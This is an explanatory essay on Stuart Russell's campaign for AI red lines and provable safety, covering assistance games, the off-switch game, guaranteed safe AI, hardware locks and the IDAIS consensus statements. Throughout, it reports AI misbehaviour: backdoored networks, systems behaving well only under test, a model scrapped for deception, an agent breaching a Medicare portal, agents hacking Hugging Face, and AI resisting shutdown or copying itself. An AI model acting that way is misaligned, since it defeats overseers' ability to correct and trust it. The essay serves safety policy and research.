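# Stuart Russell's campaign for international AI red lines and provably safe AI since 2023

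## Russell's argument that developers must prove their systems safe

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig, he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook since 1995. He co-founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence and is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Since 2023 he has campaigned for governments to make companies prove to a regulator that an AI system is safe before releasing it. Nobody can yet say exactly what "safe" means for a machine with such a wide range of abilities, so he would begin with a few *red lines*, things AI must never do, such as copy itself or break into computers. He has taken the proposal to the US Senate and to meetings with Chinese scientists, and in September 2025 a global call for red lines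 took up the same idea.

### The standard model and its replacement

According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, Russell has said since the 1990s that AI is both an opportunity and a threat, and that a fairly simple change of approach would bring its benefits with less risk.

Russell wants to change what he calls the *standard model* of AI. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traced it to philosophy and economics, where a rational agent is one whose actions are likely to achieve its objectives. AI researchers applied that definition to machines. People supply the objective (checkmate, the cheapest route, a numerical reward to maximise) and the machine works out how to achieve it. Control theory, statistics and operations research take the same approach, which has worked very well on self-contained problems such as Go. Russell nevertheless calls it a mistake, because outside the laboratory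 people cannot specify what they want completely and correctly.

Russell warns that a machine may pursue a fixed objective that people have specified wrongly. He names this failure after King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, drink and family to the wish. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, his July 2023 statement to a US Senate subcommittee, he gave social media as an early example. He said that companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to change users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. The evidence he cited comes from theoretical analysis and simulation, because large-scale experiments would need access that the companies refuse. A more capable system could resist interference, acquire resources or deceive people to achieve its objective. In his view, large language models make the problem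 worse. Developers train them to imitate human writing, which people produce in pursuit of many different goals, so a model may absorb goals that nobody chose or can inspect.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell bases his alternative on three principles: the machine's only aim is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The *assistance game* expresses these principles mathematically. In the simplest version, a person and a robot pursue the same reward in the same world, but only the person knows what the reward is. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and revises it as the person chooses, asks, commands or does nothing. The person may also act to teach the robot about the reward, and the robot can interpret the action accordingly.

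Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that a robot unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets the person decide, the person will permit the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where U is the action's unknown value to the person, and this can never be less than E[U] or 0. The advantage vanishes once the robot is certain of U, which is why Russell emphasises uncertainty so heavily. It also shrinks if the person often judges wrongly.

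Russell listed human errors of judgment among the open problems. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed that the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Preferences also change over time, and a machine might mould them into something easier to satisfy. An older problem is how to weigh one person's interests against another's. In a footnote to his July 2023 testimony, Russell conceded that assistance games, his own design, were far from ready to be a template imposed by law, so he had to ask Congress for something else.

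### From research problem to regulation

In 2022 Russell still expected scientists to agree on designs for provably beneficial AI first, which would then give policymakers something concrete to require. He also thought general-purpose AI was not close.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause on "giant AI experiments". Russell signed it. He explained the letter in a Guardian article of 2 April and argued that governments must step in if the big technology firms refuse to see the risks, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023). In July he told senators that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was much closer than they had previously estimated.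 He defines AGI as machines that match or exceed human ability in every relevant dimension.

Russell's own forecast was more cautious. He wrote that more data and computing power were unlikely to produce AGI by themselves, and that several breakthroughs were missing: a design that guarantees a consistent internal model of the world, a truly cumulative way to learn and discover, and a way to plan and manage activity over long periods. By late 2026 AI could sustain long projects and make discoveries. Jarred Sumner (July 2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described moving about 535,000 lines of code to a new language in 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that OpenAI's AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in complexity theory. It is harder to believe that AI had a reliably consistent world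 model, because Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly.

Russell argued for early regulation whatever the forecast, because nobody could say when the remaining breakthroughs needed for AGI would come, and he thought it better to prepare too early than too late. He reminded the senators that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard read the remark the next morning, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction.

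### What Russell asked the Senate for

In his testimony of 25 July 2023, Russell began his case for regulation with two gaps in knowledge. Nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would exclude exactly the systems that threaten human survival, and nobody had an approved design that regulators could require, as they can with standard nuclear reactors. The existing remedy was to train a model on human ratings of its answers. Russell thought a reactor of similar quality would leak all the time and explode frequently.

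Makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants must already demonstrate that their products meet stated criteria before they may sell or operate them. Sandwich makers must do the same, and food safety experts say sandwiches face far more rules than AI does. Russell wrote that AI providers must supply this demonstration for their systems, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it."

He then proposed rules that regulators could state immediately, banning conduct that hardly anyone would defend. In July he named self-replication, breaking into other computer systems and defaming real people, and suggested a further rule against divulging secret information picked up in training. At that point he emphasized withdrawing any system that misbehaved. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a Senate forum on 6 December, went further and put the onus on developers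 to demonstrate safety rigorously before release. While "safe" remained too vague to enforce, he wrote, regulators could "at minimum require proofs" that a system would not cross what he now called red lines by doing certain obviously unacceptable things.

A system that crossed a red line would be terminated immediately and removed from the market, and its provider might be fined. This requires a way to turn the system off, so the July testimony includes a *termination obligation*, which Russell took from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Every provider would have to build in a demonstrably effective way to stop the system and any copies or active offshoots it had made, and to use it on detecting a trigger such as self-replication. This is harder to enforce for open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Under the December statement, every copy would have to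 register itself and carry code that lets a regulator shut it down. But Russell says earlier in the same document that stripping the safeguards from open models is trivially easy, and shutdown code seems no harder to remove. To counter deliberate evasion, he proposes hardware that runs only approved software.

Russell considered these requirements necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a system could respect every red line and still manipulate its users or do harm that nobody had thought to list. He expected much of the benefit to come indirectly. A developer that has to prove what its system will never do must be able to predict and control the system's behaviour, which gives it a commercial reason to do the research that builders of opaque models can otherwise put off. As he put it in September 2023, "It puts the existential risk on the company" (Fortune, 2023).

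Russell has also proposed a limit on how much risk is tolerable. In a press interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he started from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of one in ten million a year and argued that the figure for human extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those multiples match a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe (a figure the interviewer attributes to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai) spread evenly over a century. But the 10 per cent is an executive's guess, whereas engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. The threshold reflects how strict Russell thinks the law should be, but nobody yet has a method for showing that an AI system meets it.

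### Which behaviours make good red lines

In March 2025, Russell and eight fellow members of a World Economic Forum council on the future of AI tried to specify what a list of red lines should include. Their paper, *AI red lines*, separates unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. A red line on use restricts what people may do with AI, as the European Union's AI Act does for video surveillance, and governments would normally enforce it with penalties afterwards. A behavioural red line restricts what the system itself may do, whatever anyone has asked of it. For example, an AI assistant must not spy on people through their webcams, even if that would help it with a legitimate request. Because this is a constraint on the technology, regulators can impose design requirements in advance.

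Russell and his co-authors want a behavioural red line to meet three criteria. *Clarity* means that the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. *Obvious unacceptability* means that a violation does severe harm and plainly offends against social norms. *Universality* means that the line holds across contexts, countries and times. They add that compliance should take real engineering, well beyond a filter on the system's output, since otherwise the rule would do nothing for safety standards. Their nine examples, which they offer for discussion without recommending that governments enact them, forbid an AI system to:

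- replicate itself autonomously;
- break into computer systems;
- advise on weapons of mass destruction;
- attack people physically, except perhaps in authorised military settings;
- impersonate a human;
- defame real people;
- conduct unauthorised surveillance;
- disseminate private information;
- discriminate.

The co-authors acknowledge that some of these fail the test. Whether a piece of chemistry counts as advice on weapons depends on what the user intends and already knows, so that line is unclear. Defamation has grey areas, and its definition varies between jurisdictions. Countries also disagree about which groups discrimination law should protect. Yet defamation was one of the "obviously unacceptable" behaviours on Russell's short list of December 2023, and help with biological weapons is among the gravest dangers he described to the Senate. The most serious harms are not always the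 easiest to define, so a regulator who began with the clearest lines would leave some of the worst harms for later.

The rule against breaking into computer systems looks much stronger, as an incident from 2026 can illustrate, though the example is not Russell's. Information Age (November 2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The rule is fairly clear here, because the agent either had permission to be there or did not. It also meets the test of universality, since most countries outlaw unauthorised access. The incident fits the criterion of obvious unacceptability less well. The prime minister called it "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, so the breach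 violated the norm without doing the severe harm that the criterion also mentions.

Under Russell's rule, OpenAI would have had to show beforehand that the agent would not enter systems without authorisation, and an innocent instruction from a user would have been no excuse. After the breach, the company would have had to shut the agent down and withdraw it. The case shows that the rule would also need to make providers report breaches, because a duty to shut an agent down on detection achieves little if months can pass before the victim hears of the breach. The rule would also need to cover agents that a company runs in-house, which a certificate required only for release would not do.

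### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

Russell told the Senate that the inner workings of large language models are a mystery even to those who build them. If so, no developer can prove much about what such a model will never do, and a law requiring proof would in effect ban the industry's leading products. Russell accepts that consequence in the sentence already quoted. If a product can't be shown to be safe, that is a problem with the product, and no other dangerous industry treats it as grounds for waiving the requirement. The rule would also apply only to release, so research towards systems that could pass could continue.

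That is a good answer to who should carry the burden of proof, but the comparison with aircraft helps Russell less on how heavy that burden should be. Aviation authorities certify aeroplanes on the strength of tests, analysis and very low failure rates, without requiring mathematical proof of safety. Manufacturers also know how to build an aeroplane that passes, whereas AI has no accepted safe design, according to the July testimony. Russell's position is softer in the 2025 article, where he and his co-authors call formal proof "the gold standard" but allow other approaches. One is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. If a regulator insisted on mathematical proof, today's language models would have to leave the market until researchers built something different (the guaranteed safe AI framework is one attempt).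 If the regulator accepted a strong safety case, developers might be able to show that their systems respect some of the red lines, but the assurance would be weaker than the word "proof" suggests.

A ban would sacrifice economic benefits, and Russell himself has given the largest estimate of them. In 2022 he valued general-purpose AI at 13.5 quadrillion dollars, based on its giving everyone on Earth a respectable living standard. Opponents also argue that restraint would hand the lead to a rival. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report whose title means "Don't slow down, certify", reports that President Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe as "fake" and warned that legal limits would help China. But when Russell made his case in 2023, China already had rules for generative AI, and he complained that the United States and Britain had no red lines.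 He answers the financial argument by saying that humanity has the right to stop a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous, whatever investors have already spent on it.

### Certification instead of a slower race

By the autumn of 2026, industry leaders were also asking for restraint, but of a kind that Russell rejected. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who had testified beside Russell at the July 2023 hearing, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He wrote that building too fast is reckless, but that not building at all would deprive people of the benefits; his own father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. He compared the policy to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows the field without stopping the race. He proposed putting independent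 evaluators inside the companies and setting common standards for leading developers in democratic countries, then seeking a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

Russell replied to Amodei in the Guardian in September. According to InternetUA's summary, he thought the safety car was the wrong comparison, because safety requirements should not depend on how much time a slowdown happens to provide. A new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and been certified, even if that takes more than a year. He contrasted this with Boeing launching a new model every year and hoping there would be time to finish testing. He did see common ground, because Amodei also wrote that models that reach a given level of capability should need certificates showing that they meet specified safety criteria. Russell took this to be essentially the red-lines approach. The two still differ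 over a model that lacks this evidence, which certification would block and pacing alone would only delay.

OpenAI soon gave him an example when it scrapped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed the model to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quotes Russell's response, "I think it's about time." InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), an account of the same October interview, reports that he again rejected the slowdown proposed by Anthropic's leaders and called for mandatory state certification before a model reaches the market. He also regretted having used the term "alignment", since it leads people to expect machines that know exactly what humans want, a goal he considers unattainable. The certification he wants could establish only the narrower claim that a system will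 not cross certain lines. For everything else he still relies on an older idea. In an interview reported in November by Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he again proposed machines that remain uncertain about their goals.

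## How an AI system could be proved safe, and the objections

A regulator could not demand proof of safety until someone had worked out what such a proof looks like. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote with 16 others, gave a detailed answer. The paper grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) found that they had similar plans.

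In *guaranteed safe AI*, the developer supplies a mathematical description of how the system affects the world (the *world model*) and another of which effects are acceptable (the *safety specification*). A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

### What testing can show

Companies now rely mainly on tests, including *red-teaming*, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this finds real faults, and testing led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. But failing to find faults is weak evidence that none exist. Evaluators tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

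Russell gave the Senate two more reasons for doubt in July 2023. Whoever trains a neural network can put an undetectable backdoor in it, so that a specially built input produces any output the trainer wants. His research group had also shown that an average human could use an unusual but legal style to beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player.

Some tests allow a numerical estimate of risk. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. The estimate also assumes that road conditions stay the same, but they may change if other drivers become more aggressive around cautious self-driving cars. An AI system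 that can recognise a test poses a worse problem, because it may behave well only while it is being tested.

### The parts of a guarantee

In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust. C lets a program write beyond the memory set aside for it, which attackers exploit. Rust prevents most errors of this kind.

The world model takes a situation and an action by the AI system and returns what could happen next. For the translated program, the model can be small, covering which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do (for example, send any message but not touch the chip). A household robot needs a far bigger model that includes floor plans and people. The model gives probabilities where they are known. Otherwise it can list possibilities, such as a person stepping left, stepping right or standing still, and the proof must then hold for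 every one.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Level 0 has no model, and the developer's assumptions are only implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is one proved faithful to the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A world model fails when it leaves out something that matters. For example, attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in their hardware.

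The safety specification assigns each combination of system and world model a score between 0 and 1. For the translation, it requires the Rust program to do what the C program does and to be free of certain classes of security flaw. These requirements can conflict. Suppose the C program has room for a 64-character message and overruns its memory on a longer one. Removing that flaw would change the program's behaviour. Someone has to decide what should happen to long messages, because a proof cannot settle that.

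Specifications run from level 0 to level 7. At level 2, the rule is in ordinary language and an opaque AI system interprets it. At level 3, people write formal rules for a few limited properties, as engineers already do to stop robots colliding. Level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context. Between these extremes, developers often have to use a stand-in for what they care about. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

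The verifier takes the system, the world model and the specification, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Verifiers are rated from 0 to 10. Trying both programs on a few inputs would be level 1, and a tool that automatically searches for inputs on which they differ would be level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. A proof that the programs agree on every permitted input would be level 9, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a human to follow. The verifier's most common failure is not finding a proof, even when the program is safe. A false proof is less of a worry, because proofs can be checked with a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect.

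In this example the verifier checks only the Rust program, so it makes no difference whether the language model that wrote it is trustworthy or deceptive. Other systems can also avoid the need to examine the model, provided that the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

### What a proof is worth if the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues work out in a footnote how errors in the world model weaken a safety proof. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved the system safe for n steps. The model is right at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If it is right at every step, the proof holds in reality. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, that probability is at least about 0.905, so even a flawless proof guarantees safety with a probability of only about 90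 per cent.

The figure falls to 0.37 over 10,000 steps. Russell's limit on extinction risk is at most one in 100 million a year. For a system that acts once a second, the formula could guarantee that limit only if ε were below about 3 × 10^−16, and nobody can measure an error rate that small. The true risk may be much lower than the formula allows, because a wrong prediction need not lead to harm. Developers can also keep n small by deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again, as the paper suggests. But a system that searches for the best plan may end up in exactly the cases where the model is wrong, which would make an ε measured in ordinary use too low.

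### Whether the world can be modelled

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the plan fails because of its world model. He writes that proofs are about symbols, and that no engineered system in the physical world comes with a proof of good behaviour today. One of his main examples is a DNA synthesis machine that must refuse harmful sequences. Predicting precisely whether a new virus would hurt people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in an earlier proposal for such machines, were in effect asking for "a thousand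 years of progress in microbiology".

A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked a stronger claim than the 2024 paper makes, since the paper describes synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine can compare an order with a list of known pathogens without simulating any people. But the paper also makes the stronger claim, in an example where an AI agent verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit for any given sequence. Dickson's objection defeats that example for now. It does not rule out checking orders against a list, though a list would miss a newly designed virus.

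Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that if AI can carry out elaborate dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. This last reply is not enough, because it suggests only that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the dangerous system, and a regulator needs one that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework only moves the problem, and would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why.

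### Whether anyone can define harm

The paper's appendix defines harm formally. It assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation a default utility, which is the utility one would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when another action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a medical AI recommends a drug that leaves a patient with an outcome scored at 0.4, when another drug would have given 0.8. Under the definition, the recommendation harms the patient if the default outcome is 0.6, but not if the default is 0.3 because patients with this disease usually do badly. The definition is precise, but its verdict depends on a default that somebody has to choose. The paper calls for society to settle such criteria by collective deliberation, and suggests that AI could help by finding cases where two candidate specifications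 disagree. It describes applying the definition in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Whether proofs can reach neural networks

Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, which Hatfield-Dodds considers far too many for verification tools. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the job, but the proof would then describe an idealized machine rather than the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing parts of a network with ordinary software that people can verify, in addition to checking outputs. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but expects machine learning to keep outperforming it at some tasks, so some unverified systems would stay in use.

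Newer theoretical work suggests further limits. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Panigrahy and Sharan define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and define AGI much as Russell does. They prove that if a system is safe in this sense and people assume it is safe, it cannot be AGI.

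Neither result rules out proving that a system respects a red line. A ban on breaking into computers has little to do with false claims, and hard cases matter less if engineers can avoid them. Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, made the second point in a reply to Dickson: "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified." Nobody designed today's language models that way, so his reply supports Russell's hope for a different kind of AI more than it supports certifying them.

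A successful proof can also leave most of the risk unaddressed. Dickson cites the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers proved that certain internal bugs would not make the software fail, but this did not prove that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions. Dalrymple and colleagues propose adding monitors that check for signs that the world model is wrong, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when it is.

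Dickson also objects on practical grounds that a proof helps only if it describes the machine actually in use, and that someone chatting with a model over the internet cannot tell which model is answering. He concludes that inspectors would need continuous access to a company's hardware and source code, and doubts that the leading laboratories would agree.

### Chips that check the proof

Russell proposes building the safety check into hardware. Software would come with a proof of its own safety (*proof-carrying code*), and the chip would run it only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof may take years, but checking one is quick and requires no trust in whoever wrote it. If someone removed a safety feature that the proof depends on, the proof would no longer match the code and the altered copy would not run. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar foundation of verified sensors, memory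 and processors that reveal tampering. Their simpler suggestions include AI chips that work only in one place, expire after a set time or respond to a remote kill switch.

In November 2026 Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR why he thinks such measures are urgent. According to Daily Baltic's summary, he warned about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Within a year, he said, they could be as great a security threat as giving weapons to billions of people, because users can remove the safeguards and get help with biological weapons. Nobody can contain a model after its release, so he suggested that manufacturers build an unremovable lock into chips. He also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, which he admitted would be hard to build. It would use a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

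The proof check faces the same obstacle. The program that runs a language model is fairly small, and the model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that the program treats as data. A chip could confirm that the program never overruns its memory and still run a model that helps design pathogens. To prevent that, the proof would have to cover the numbers, and nobody knows how to write such a proof. A lock that accepts only models with a regulator's digital signature looks more practical, but it would only enforce licensing, without proving anything about the model. Chips already in use would not have the lock. Another commenter on Dickson's essay, a self-described "great proponent of proof-carrying code", still found the proposals Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic".

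### Cheaper proofs, same specifications

Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems but not, in the near term, with modelling the world. He has been right about the theorems. Nora Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf AI models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Early in 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rebuild zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

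The zlib theorem is useful partly because it is easy to state. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of "this model will not help anyone build a weapon", and faster proving will not produce one. Ammann herself makes the general point that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against".

Ammann directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has changed course as proofs have become easier to produce. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple with a plan to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had abandoned an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Every leading model of the previous year had been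 more capable than he expected, so he thought general models would soon acquire most of the skills needed. ARIA moved the money to its verification tools.

ARIA then retreated from the gatekeeper. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, but now considered that assumption false. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. By December 2026 the £59 million programme was putting £22 million into eight projects that use AI to prove software and hardware secure, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

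Most of this work uses AI to prove other things safe, not to prove AI itself safe. It could still help with one of Russell's red lines, because an agent cannot exploit a flaw that does not exist. For example, in a US military research programme between 2012 and 2017, expert attackers failed to break a helicopter's verified flight-control software. ARIA also aims to contain AI agents, which is closer to the original idea. But a secure container only limits what an agent can access and does not ensure that the agent uses that access safely.

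### Proof without perfect alignment

Russell's demand for proof is compatible with his remark in October 2026 that perfect alignment is unattainable. According to InternetUA, he also objected to the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run. He was giving up on level 7 of the scale for specifications, the complete account of what people want, but a red line needs only a limited rule, closer to level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that nothing pushes it to keep optimising. A system can do this for "do not copy yourself", but not for "maximise human welfare". Russell can therefore demand proof that a system will not copy itself, while leaving human welfare to machines that stay uncertain about human preferences.

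Even the short rules take work to formalise. To define self-replication, a regulator would have to say whether it includes a routine backup or a second copy of an agent that a user starts on purpose. To prove that an agent never enters a computer without permission, the developer would need a world model that records who has authorised what on every machine the agent can reach.

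## From scientists' dialogues to a global call for red lines

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell separated the technical problem of building safe AI systems from the governance problem of ensuring that developers build only safe ones. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he said that governance requires coordinated international action because AI's harms cross borders.

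### A race nobody can leave alone

Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing. He told the news agency AFP at the summit that each of them "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because investors would fire them. Some had told him so privately. In the interview, which Courthouse News ran as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he put the responsibility on governments and said that letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty".

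A race like this is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced. Suppose two developers score 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing always scores one point more than holding back, so both race and score 1. If a government fines anyone who races more than 1 point, holding back becomes the better choice in every case, and both developers score 3. If the government catches only one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 4 points to have the same effect.

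No government stands above the United States and China, so they would have to agree between themselves on the penalties and how to detect violations. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, also describes their rivalry in military AI as a prisoner's dilemma. But the dilemma is milder if a country racing alone might lose control of what it builds. Suppose that risk lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 2. Each side then does best to hold back if the other does, so it mainly needs assurance that the other will. Persuading leaders of the danger could therefore weaken their incentive to race. Russell said in New Delhi, "It really helps if each of the governments understand this issue."

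### What the scientists agreed

Russell had started by bringing scientists together in October 2023, when he, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yao and Zhang are professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

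Their joint statement, printed in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), already contained the termination rule and the burden of proof that Russell had proposed to the US Senate. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators during training as well as before deployment. The scientists also wanted governments to register powerful models and monitor large data centres, and leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Russell said that if developers could not demonstrate safety, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Because he included building, the requirement would also cover agents that companies run in-house.

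The Oxford statement did not say what the red lines were. The next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- *Autonomous replication or improvement*: be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.
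- *Power seeking*: "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- *Assisting weapon development*: "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical arms.
- *Cyberattacks*: be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- *Deception*: be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

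The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from having an ability, even if it never uses it. That makes them stricter than rules about conduct and somewhat easier to test, since an evaluator can ask a model to try. The cyberattack line already looks hard to keep. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI ran. Those agents crossed the Beijing line only if they were able to carry out an attack that causes serious losses or equivalent harm.

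A year later, Russell and his World Economic Forum colleagues drew up their own examples but left out power seeking, self-improvement and deceiving overseers. These behaviours are the most closely tied to losing control of AI and among the hardest to define.

In Beijing the scientists put the burden of proof on developers, but would accept "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Thorough testing might therefore be enough, which is less than Russell had asked the US Senate to require three months earlier. The signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials. The organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the officials "expressed enthusiasm"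 but mentions no commitment by any of them.

### From a list to enforcement

The four original conveners called the third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, describes proposals on emergencies, safety assurance and verification.

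To prepare for emergencies, the scientists wanted each country to have an authority that registers models and collects incident reports. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on tripwires and contingency plans.

Their safety assurance framework starts with early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be getting close to a red line. For example, a model that could complete most of the steps needed to copy itself to another computer might pass the threshold without yet being able to cross the line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For those above it, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) requires a safety case with a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and governments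 could require experts to approve it before the developer trained the model further. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if it left the conditions the safety case assumed.

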